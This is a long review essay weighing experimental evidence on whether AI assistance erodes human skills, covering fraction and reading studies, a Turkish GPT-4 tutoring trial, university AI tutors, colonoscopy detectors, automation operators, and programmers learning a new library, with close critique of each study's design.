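In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups had to solve the last three problems unaided. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −0.45). The AI group also skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with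 11% for the control group.

But before comparing the groups, Liu and colleagues had excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. A control participant who could not add fractions would be excluded for solving too few problems, whereas someone just as weak in the AI group could pass by copying. The control group shrank from 163 to 120, and the AI group only from 191 to 185. The exclusions therefore removed the weakest members of the control group but left those of the AI group in the comparison. If the same share of the AI group had been excluded, and the extra people excluded had all scored zero on the final problems, the rest would have averaged about 75% and the gap would have disappeared. That is an extreme case, and the exclusions probably had a much smaller effect, but the first experiment can't show how large the loss was, or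 even that there was one.

Liu and colleagues corrected this problem in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first solved three easy problems unaided, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong or failed the attention check, which was 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions it had already seen, and removed it before the final problems so that both groups experienced the same interruption. The AI group now solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the effect size d went from −0.45 to −0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). The loss was probably real, but it was small and might be close to nothing. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

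Some weaknesses remain. The instructions encouraged control participants, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time, and having pen and paper already at hand makes fractions easier. One of the three final problems had also appeared among the practice problems in both experiments, so a third of the test partly measured memory. Skipped problems counted as wrong, so if everyone who skipped could have found the answer, half of the six-point gap would reflect willingness to try rather than ability. Participants received the same payment regardless of their score, so they lost no money by giving up.

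It is also unlikely that these adults forgot how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The participants who mostly asked for answers scored 11 points lower at the end than on their baseline test, but the baseline problems each took one step and most of the final ones took more. The control group more likely did better because they had just practised on 11 problems and many in the AI group had not. Missing that practice every evening would still be a serious matter for school pupils.

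The third experiment tested reading comprehension in 201 people, using questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. After five practice questions, the AI group averaged 76% correct on three new questions, compared with 89% in the control group (d = −0.42). The AI group also skipped more questions (8% against 1%), with any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. The effect is therefore not limited to arithmetic. However, only 168 people remained after exclusions, and the baseline was a single question.

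### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants in the AI group how they had used the assistant. These participants' final scores differed considerably.

| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved at the end | Skipped at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
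| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the study doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers are not. People who ask for hints may care more about doing the problems well. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had similar baseline scores, which makes a large difference in initial skill less likely. But the people who didn't use the AI at all scored 12 points higher than the control group, though both had worked alone. The assistant can hardly have caused that difference, and it is more likely that people who ignore an available shortcut do better on the final test anyway, in a way that the three easy baseline problems did not detect. The same kind of difference could account for some or all of the gap between the people who took hints and those who took answers. To find out, researchers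 would have to assign some people to an assistant that gives only hints.

All of these tests took place minutes after people lost access to the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, which makes unaided work feel harder. If so, the feeling might fade by the next morning or build up with daily use. Liu and colleagues say they do not know how long the effect lasts, and their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. A test within minutes can show a short-term drop but not a lasting loss, and it falls short of what Fan means by K1.

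### Forecasting from assisted scores

Employers and teachers often have only assisted work to judge by. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested how misleading this can be. They gave 124 American graduates puzzles that required putting six objects in order according to five rules. Participants solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. In two of the conditions, they could give up a few points to learn the correct position of one object. The help came from a simulated assistant that was always right, so the study separates the effect of having help from that of bad advice.

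Wu and colleagues measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute, and used each person's rate in the middle phase to predict their rate at the end. The prediction was too high by 0.22 objects a minute for the 49 people who had asked the AI for help, and too low by 0.15 for the 75 who had not. So of two people who performed equally well in the middle phase, one who had used the AI would on average be about 0.37 objects a minute slower than one who hadn't, once both worked alone. The error is modest, since the people who had used help still placed 3.42 objects a minute at the end, but it consistently overstates their ability. It would presumably be larger with an assistant that gave the whole solution.

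The results of this study could have arisen without anyone losing ability. The average rate rose in every condition, by 1.95 objects a minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if help displaces practice, but the difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient, one-sided test at the 10% level. The three groups were equally accurate at the end, but the group that had received cheap help was slower, taking 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for the group without AI.

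The share of time a person spent working before asking for help predicted how much she improved, but the number of times she asked did not. In the statistical model, each additional minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy at the end and 2.5% faster answers. This supports the idea that A matters more than the amount of AI use, though the evidence is limited because people chose how long to think before asking.

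### Which losses matter

Even a well-run experiment that finds a lasting loss of ability can't, by measurement alone, show whether the loss matters. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that people who can no longer navigate by the stars but now have GPS have been deskilled but not disempowered. In their view, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to recognise what she values or to act on those values. A person can also be disempowered without losing a skill. Someone who lets an AI write her comment on a planning proposal, and sends it although it misstates her position, has acted against her values even though she can still write as well as before.

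*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a philosophy conference paper, reaches a similar position by starting from the aims of education. It proposes that people should avoid losing the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy, and names three kinds: the general capacity to make informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills that democratic decision-making needs, and capacities that AI cannot simulate at all, such as moral thinking. On this view, it is fine to use a pocket calculator, but not to use a language model to choose whom to date or to write a first academic essay. The third kind is the least secure because it relies on a disputed claim about what AI can do. People would surely still have reason to make their own moral decisions if a machine learned to imitate them.

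Even GPS can harm some people. Bernstein, in *Yes, GPS apps make you worse at navigating*, accepts the loss of skill because people have long used technology to extend their abilities. That seems right for a driver looking for a hotel. An essay on the website of the National Education Policy Center describes Inuit hunters who had adopted rifles and snowmobiles but kept the deep knowledge of the land that their elders considered fundamental. GPS let hunters travel with very little of that knowledge, but a hunter whose device fails far from home needs it. Reading the land is part of seeing the world accurately for him, so the criterion that Sharma and colleagues propose leads to a different answer than it does for the driver.

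Autonomy can't be the only consideration, though. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) separates the worry that a tool will fail from the worry about losing a skill that is valuable in itself. More reliable tools reduce only the first worry, because a person whose AI did all her thinking about what to aim for in life would be no better off for it, however well the AI worked. A doctor's ability to spot precancerous lesions matters because the tool might fail. Her autonomy doesn't depend on this skill, but her patients do whenever the AI is unavailable. A rule that protected only the skills people need for their own autonomy would not protect those patients.

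An adult who can no longer multiply 37 by 24 in her head has lost little if she carries a phone. But if she also can't tell that a monthly loan payment is ten times too high, or that she has mistyped a figure, she has lost part of her ability to understand her own situation, which matters by either standard. For children, the loss can also affect later learning. Liu and colleagues defend their choice of fractions by arguing that pupils need them to learn algebra, so a child who never masters fractions loses access to whatever depends on algebra. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* also appeals to a right to an open future, which fits this case well.

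Delegating writing also affects some people more than others. *Healthy skepticism in AI* warns that people who delegate writing get less practice in organising thoughts, evaluating sources and recognising credible information. A lawyer with thirty years of experience who has an AI draft her routine letters still gets that practice elsewhere. A student writing her first essay may have no other chance to discover flaws in her argument, and that practice matters more for her than the finished essay.

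A judge should therefore decide which part of a skill matters, and to whom, before choosing the test. If the adult with the phone took a test of long multiplication, it would show a loss that hardly affects her life, but it would not show whether she can still spot an absurd loan offer. The student needs a test of whether she can find the flaw in an unfamiliar argument by herself. If she does this as well as students who wrote their own essays, it matters much less that her unaided prose is clumsier than theirs.

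## Teaching: when help with the work replaces learning

Teachers set problems so that students will practise, and seldom need the answers themselves. In one problem from a trial at a Turkish high school, students had to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student working alone first has to remember that parallel lines have the same slope. Then she has to find the slope of the given line, and she may wrongly take it to be 2, the number in front of the x. If she sketches the resulting line, she will see that it crosses the original. She then rearranges the equation, gets a slope of 2/3 and arrives at 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

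Each of these steps can teach her something. Recalling the rule about slopes makes it easier to recall next time. She learns from the mistake which part she had not understood, and correcting it gives her a method she can use on another line. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call these steps "desirable difficulties", but they are desirable only if the student can overcome them. Someone who has never heard of slopes will learn little from an hour alone with this problem, and Fan describes a trial in which novices given only prompts to reflect often failed to act on them.

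When an assistant supplies the answer, the student skips all of this and copies out a correct solution. Mistakes would have shown both her and her teacher that something was wrong, but the teacher sees a page of right answers and moves on to the next topic. The student may not notice the problem either, because she has just followed a clear explanation and can easily mistake that for being able to solve the problem herself.

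### One model with two sets of instructions

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the Turkish trial, which they ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in grades nine to eleven. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The school had placed students in their ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems, then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

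The classes differed only in how they practised. The control classes had their notes and textbooks. A second group had laptops with a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third had the same model, instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Practice and exam both counted towards students' grades, and the researchers hired independent graders to mark them. The control classes averaged 28.4 points out of 100 in practice and 32.1 in the exam.

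| | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | +13.7 points (48% higher) | −5.4 points (17% lower) |
| Guided GPT-4 | +36.1 points (127% higher) | −0.4 points (no detectable difference) |

The 17% loss is relative to a low average score and amounts to 5.4 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point to 10. For the guided version, the interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so a small loss remains possible. Students who used the guided version scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but it did not help them in the exam. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) points out that a school that looked only at the practice work might have concluded that AI had dramatically improved learning.

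The students also misjudged how AI had affected their learning. Those who used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those who used the guided version thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the loss. The first is that students learned wrong methods from GPT-4, which was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it ten times for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems. But its reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores without any detectable effect on the matching exam problems. The second explanation is that students copied its answers. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. Students' messages also support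 this, since the most common one to plain GPT-4 asked for the answer. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that students tend to use standard AI tools as an "answer machine".

Copying is the better explanation, but it is hard to say how much harm it does when the answers are correct. That case matters because a current model would make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4. After adjusting for GPT-4's error rates, Bastani and colleagues estimated a loss of 3.5 points on problems it always got right, with a margin of error that includes zero. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 had the correct solutions from the start, and the loss was small but probably real. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that effects did not depend on the version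 of the model, but the comparison it discusses is between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old.

The trial shows that students with plain GPT-4 got less out of an hour's practice than students with a textbook. It can't show that anyone got worse at mathematics, because the students took no unaided test on each topic beforehand, or that the difference lasted, because the exam came straight after the practice.

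### What the two prompts show about goals

Both AI groups used the same model, so any hostile aim that GPT-4 had acquired in training would have been present in both. The developers gave it no such aim in their instructions. In the plain prompt, they told the model that its goal was to tutor the student through the problem and that it should "follow the student's instructions carefully". Most students told it to give them the answer. The model was not rewarded for low exam marks, and there is no reason to think it would have replied differently if the students had been certain to do well anyway. On this reading, the trial is a clear case of capability-driven harm from a system that did what the user asked.

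On another reading, the loss came entirely from the lack of a good goal. The guided prompt told the model to help the student "develop a better understanding of core concepts", which is an aim about her ability, while the plain prompt's aim concerned the problem in front of her. The loss nearly disappeared when the researchers supplied the better goal. Someone who holds this view could call the plain version misaligned in the broad sense discussed earlier.

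The two readings are compatible, because the first is about what the loss required and the second is about what might prevent it. But the trial supports the first more firmly. The two prompts differed in more than their stated aim. The guided prompt also contained the correct solution, a list of likely mistakes with teachers' advice on how to respond, and a flat ban on giving the full solution. The ban alone might have protected the students. A textbook that prints hints without solutions imposes the same restriction, though it has no intentions. The plain prompt also stated a tutoring goal, and that did not protect the students. To find out whether the aim itself made a difference, researchers would have to test the guided prompt with and without the sentence that states it.

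A developer can change the outcome without retraining the model, but this does not mean that the plain version had a goal that the students' failure helped it reach.

### Gains with an ordinary chatbot

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more when they could use an ordinary chatbot without guardrails. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open. Everyone then took a short test without AI. The control group got 56.3% right, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations).

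A week later, the students returned and took another test and wrote another essay, both without warning or help. The AI group still scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the test (0.21 standard deviations), and graders who did not know which group each student was in rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher.

These gains are less certain than they look. The first test had only five questions, and more students in the AI group broke the rules. Leaving out the students who admitted this reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but the differences in test scores (p = 0.068) and in essays both fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

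The trial also removed one of the main reasons for using AI, finishing sooner. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more reading and searching for information. A student at home can have AI write the essay in a minute and then do something else. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge this and do not claim that AI will raise learning overall.

### Losses after a delay and in everyday study

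Two small trials that Fan reviews had less encouraging results. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Annoyance at losing the tool can hardly explain a difference measured so long afterward. Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found that, among 117 students, ChatGPT's support improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much students learned or how well they could apply it elsewhere. Students using ChatGPT also monitored their own work less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". A trial of this size could easily miss a gain or loss as large as the gain at Middlebury, so it is poor evidence that ChatGPT made no difference to learning.

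*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a preprint from the MIT Media Lab, attracted more press attention than either trial. The researchers recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tool. Connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the ChatGPT group, and most of its members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written. Critics objected to the small sample and to the way the researchers analysed the recordings. A more basic problem is that people who hand over the writing will show less of the brain activity that goes with it, whether or not they have become worse at writing. The researchers took ChatGPT away from its users in a fourth session, but only 18 of the 54 people took part, which is far too few to establish a lasting effect.

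*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines everyday study using the 3.2 million interactions, mentioned earlier, from the learning platform ALEKS. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with an interactive graph, which are harder to give to one. If students had simply become less patient, their time on both kinds should have fallen. After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on the word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade.

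It is hard to think of another cause that would mainly affect older students and the problems AI can solve. Spending less time doesn't always mean learning less, since a good explanation can save an hour of confusion. But these students' scores on supervised tests fell, which suggests that many used the time saved for something other than learning the material. The records don't show which students used AI, so the study can't measure the loss among those who did. Some of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

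### The largest trial so far

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers asked instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students, and gave them technical support rather than a standard tutor. Some classes, chosen at random, introduced the tools at once, and the others waited a term. The researchers then compared how much each class's exam results had changed from earlier years, using exams that students took without AI, typically on paper and under supervision.

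Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes. Both estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval for whole classes runs from 0.02 to 0.51. The tools included coaches that asked questions, tutors for exam practice, and simulated clients or companies that students had to interview. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they received an answer. This did not always work. One instructor changed the prompt several times, but the assistant still gave away answers to the discussion questions.

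This is strong evidence that AI can improve unaided performance over a whole term, but it does not contradict the Turkish result about unguided use. Students in the classes that waited could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, so part of the gain may have come from drawing them away from less helpful tools. An instructor who spends weeks building a tutor may also rethink the course, which would help her students even if the tutor did nothing. Li and colleagues say they had too few classes to tell which designs worked.

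Two trials from September 2026 also report good results. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested a tutor called Medly with students revising for GCSE science, which English students take at about 16. Those with Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But 31% of the 929 students never took the final test, and dropout was higher in the control group, so the remaining students may not have been comparable. *StudentBench* (2026) used questions modelled on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, and reports that students learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. It counts any difference within 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent, a generous margin when many effects in this field are about that size. In an earlier trial in British classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025),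 students with a human-supervised AI tutor did better on later topics than students with human tutors alone.

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised experiments in which learners were given AI and then tested without it, and found a mean gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of these experiments used systems built for teaching, which students at home may not have. Researchers may also be slower to publish disappointing results, and Fan cites a meta-analysis in mathematics education that found substantial signs of this. Even so, the average gain counts against the claim that AI usually harms learning, and the losses seem to come more from particular ways of using AI than from using it at all.

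### Who does the work

Contractor and Reyes explain the mixed results with a model of a student who divides her effort between researching an essay and writing it, both of which add to her knowledge. If she uses AI as a tutor, each hour of research teaches her more, so she has reason to do more of it. If she has AI write the essay, its quality no longer depends on her own knowledge or effort, so she has less reason to research or write. Whether she learns more or less overall depends on which effect is larger.

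The chat logs from Middlebury fit this account. Among the students who used AI, 61% only worked with it, mostly asking for explanations, and 9% only had it do the work for them. Graders rated this smaller group's essays 1.50 standard deviations above the control group's when AI was available, and 0.14 below a week later. However, only about 70 students used the AI, so 9% is about six people.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which everyone has the same AI and researchers randomly vary how they steer its use. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. Steering students to do more of the work themselves raised later test scores in four of them: by 0.18 standard deviations in the Turkish trial, by 0.22 in one that gave students written guidance, by 0.78 in one that led them through a sequence of prompts, and by 0.13 to 0.14 in one that made them take notes. It made no detectable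 difference in the other two. One compared a specially designed tutor with ordinary ChatGPT. The other gave students written guidance, and they pasted in fewer questions but did no better in the exam.

As noted earlier, researchers can assign the kind of help a student gets but not how hard she thinks, and this limits these experiments too. A student who has to take notes may also spend longer on the task or pay closer attention to the text, and either could raise her score.

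Comparisons between students who chose their own way of using AI are even weaker evidence. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as those without it scored just as well. But the students who rushed through homework with AI may be the ones who would have rushed anyway, so the study doesn't show that AI is harmless as long as students don't hurry. The comparison of hints with answers in the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues had the same weakness.

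The choice may also depend on what the school rewards. Contractor and Reyes argue that a student who cared only about her grade used to learn something anyway, because she had to read and write to earn the grade. Now she can get the grade for an essay she did not write. If they are right, the same chatbot could do much more harm in a course that grades homework than in one that grades a supervised exam.

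## Work: skills that fade and tasks that machines take over

A teacher can throw homework away once the student has practised on it, but an employer needs the finished work, such as a report, a repaired program or a diagnosis. A worker who finishes sooner with AI has therefore produced something of value even if she learned less. But she may become less able to do the work herself, and her employer may stop needing her to do it. Tests of what workers can do without AI provide evidence about the first risk, and hiring and employment records provide evidence about the second.

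### Why operators lose the skills they are kept for

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work of people who run industrial plants after most of the control has become automatic. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators then get no practice at controlling the plant, although the designers rely on them to control it in an emergency.

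Bainbridge described how manual skill deteriorates when automation takes over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments. A beginner overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. Timing fades without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring an automatic system may handle the plant like a beginner. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. If the readings look strange, he may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was clumsy.

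Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a plant works better by acting on it and seeing the result than by watching it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators rarely have to step in.

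She also reported a concern about the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand, and they relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have. While the first group risks deskilling, their successors risk never forming the skills at all, and a company might not discover this gap until the first group retires.

Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and did not measure how much skill operators lose. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila that observed skill loss more directly. The accountants he studied had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than ten years. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Researchers have not yet shown whether AI tools have the same effect, how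 quickly, or on whom.

### The colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI polyp detector marks suspicious spots on her screen. It makes no plans and has no model of the doctor, and it would mark the same spots whether her own skill was improving or declining. If doctors who use the detector become worse at finding adenomas on their own, a goal in the detector can't be the cause. The detector is therefore the clearest candidate for a real case of capability-driven harm.

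Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector at the end of 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Afterwards, the detector switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. For colonoscopies done without AI, the researchers compared the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma in the three months before the introduction with the share in the three months after.

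| Period | Detector | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall in detection without AI has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the last row shows that even with the detector on, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before they were given one, though this smaller difference could be due to chance. Their own detection may have declined by more than the detector could make up for. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the fall without AI has nothing to do with skill.

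A change in the patients may explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. The share of men rose, which should have increased detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the centres introduced AI. They could not adjust for every difference, though, and for more than a third of the patients they did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

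The doctors' workload also grew, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 in a period of about the same length, counting those done with and without AI. Doctors who have to fit in that many more examinations may look less carefully in each one. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

The fall was also uneven. The adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The five women account for roughly two-thirds of that shortfall. People with unusually high results in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, even if nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the two centres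 that started highest and fell furthest.

Even if the detector did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill, since three months is a short time to lose one built up over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people used to such support become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using a detector. The distinction hardly matters to a patient with a missed adenoma, but it affects recovery, because attention might return within days of the detector's removal, whereas a forgotten skill would need retraining.

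### A trial that took the detector away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an AI detector, while they used one, and after they stopped using it. Before the study, six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

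| Doctors | Before | With the detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the detector was removed than before it was introduced. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps more often at the end and three less often. The less experienced group's rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

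Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different things. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If the detector makes doctors inattentive only while they are used to having it, both results could be right, and the effect would be temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers.

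The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The detector did not help the experienced doctors even while it was on, and some may have paid it little attention, so they would have had little chance to become dependent on it. The confidence interval for this group also allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The study counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it would have missed any decline in spotting smaller ones. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced group was also about two years into the study by then and might have been expected to improve with practice, so an unchanged rate could mean that they improved less than they would have without the detector.

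*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and listed changes in the patients and the seasons among other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The colonoscopy case is therefore a clear example of what losing skills to an AI without goals would look like, but it doesn't establish that AI caused such a loss. A trial would be far more informative if it randomly assigned some doctors to use a detector for several months and others to go without, then tested both groups unaided.

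### Programmers learning a new tool

Random assignment is easier with programmers. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each participant had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

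The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper calls this a 17% difference, but it is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations, which is large for this field, but with 26 people in each group the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

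The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up the time it saved them.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group encountered more errors. The median participant without AI ran into three, compared with one in the AI group, and some could only be fixed by understanding how Trio works. Such errors are "desirable difficulties" like those in the classroom. A programmer who supervises AI-written code especially needs to be able to find errors because, like Bainbridge's operator, their main job is to notice when something is wrong.

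Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
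| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the control group. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their errors were the slowest and scored worst on the quiz, so heavy use of the assistant did not save them time. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score, which suggests that extra time helps only if the person is thinking about the code.

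These groups are tiny, and the one with the best score had only two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, and stronger programmers may have preferred to ask about concepts. Comparing the full AI group with the control group avoids this weakness and supports a conclusion about failure to form a skill. It can't show deskilling, because no participant already knew Trio.

The conditions also discouraged learning. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same $150, so nobody had a financial reason to understand the library. Many jobs with deadlines are like this, but a programmer who expects to use Trio for the next two years has more reason to learn it. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks and took no later test. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents that carry out whole programming tasks, because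 they leave the person less to do. That is plausible, and such agents are now common, but the experiment did not test them.

### Workers who lost nothing

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran a much larger experiment and found no loss. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business such as a café. Participants had to read a report with a figure and a table, work out what was wrong and write a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Straight afterwards, everyone had to explain the root cause and answer two multiple-choice questions without it.

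With the assistant, less educated participants wrote replies that scored 1.24 standard deviations higher, and more educated participants gained 0.83. Without it, less educated participants who had used it still scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. The more educated group's remaining gain was smaller and could be due to chance. Most of the benefit disappeared, but neither group scored worse on average.

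That is good evidence that people who use AI for a task don't always come away knowing less about it. It is weaker evidence about ability, because the follow-up questions concerned the same café and the same report. Someone who remembers why the café was losing customers may be no better at diagnosing the next business. Cruces and colleagues describe the questions as a check on where the gains came from, not as a general test of skill.

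How participants were paid may explain part of the difference from the programming experiment. Cruces and colleagues told participants in advance that their reward would depend on the follow-up questions as well as the task, so they had a financial reason to understand the answer they submitted. Consistent with this, heavy users of the assistant who put effort into the task did substantially better in the follow-up, while heavy users who put in little effort did well only on the task. But participants chose how much effort to put in, and no experiment has yet varied the pay while keeping the task the same.

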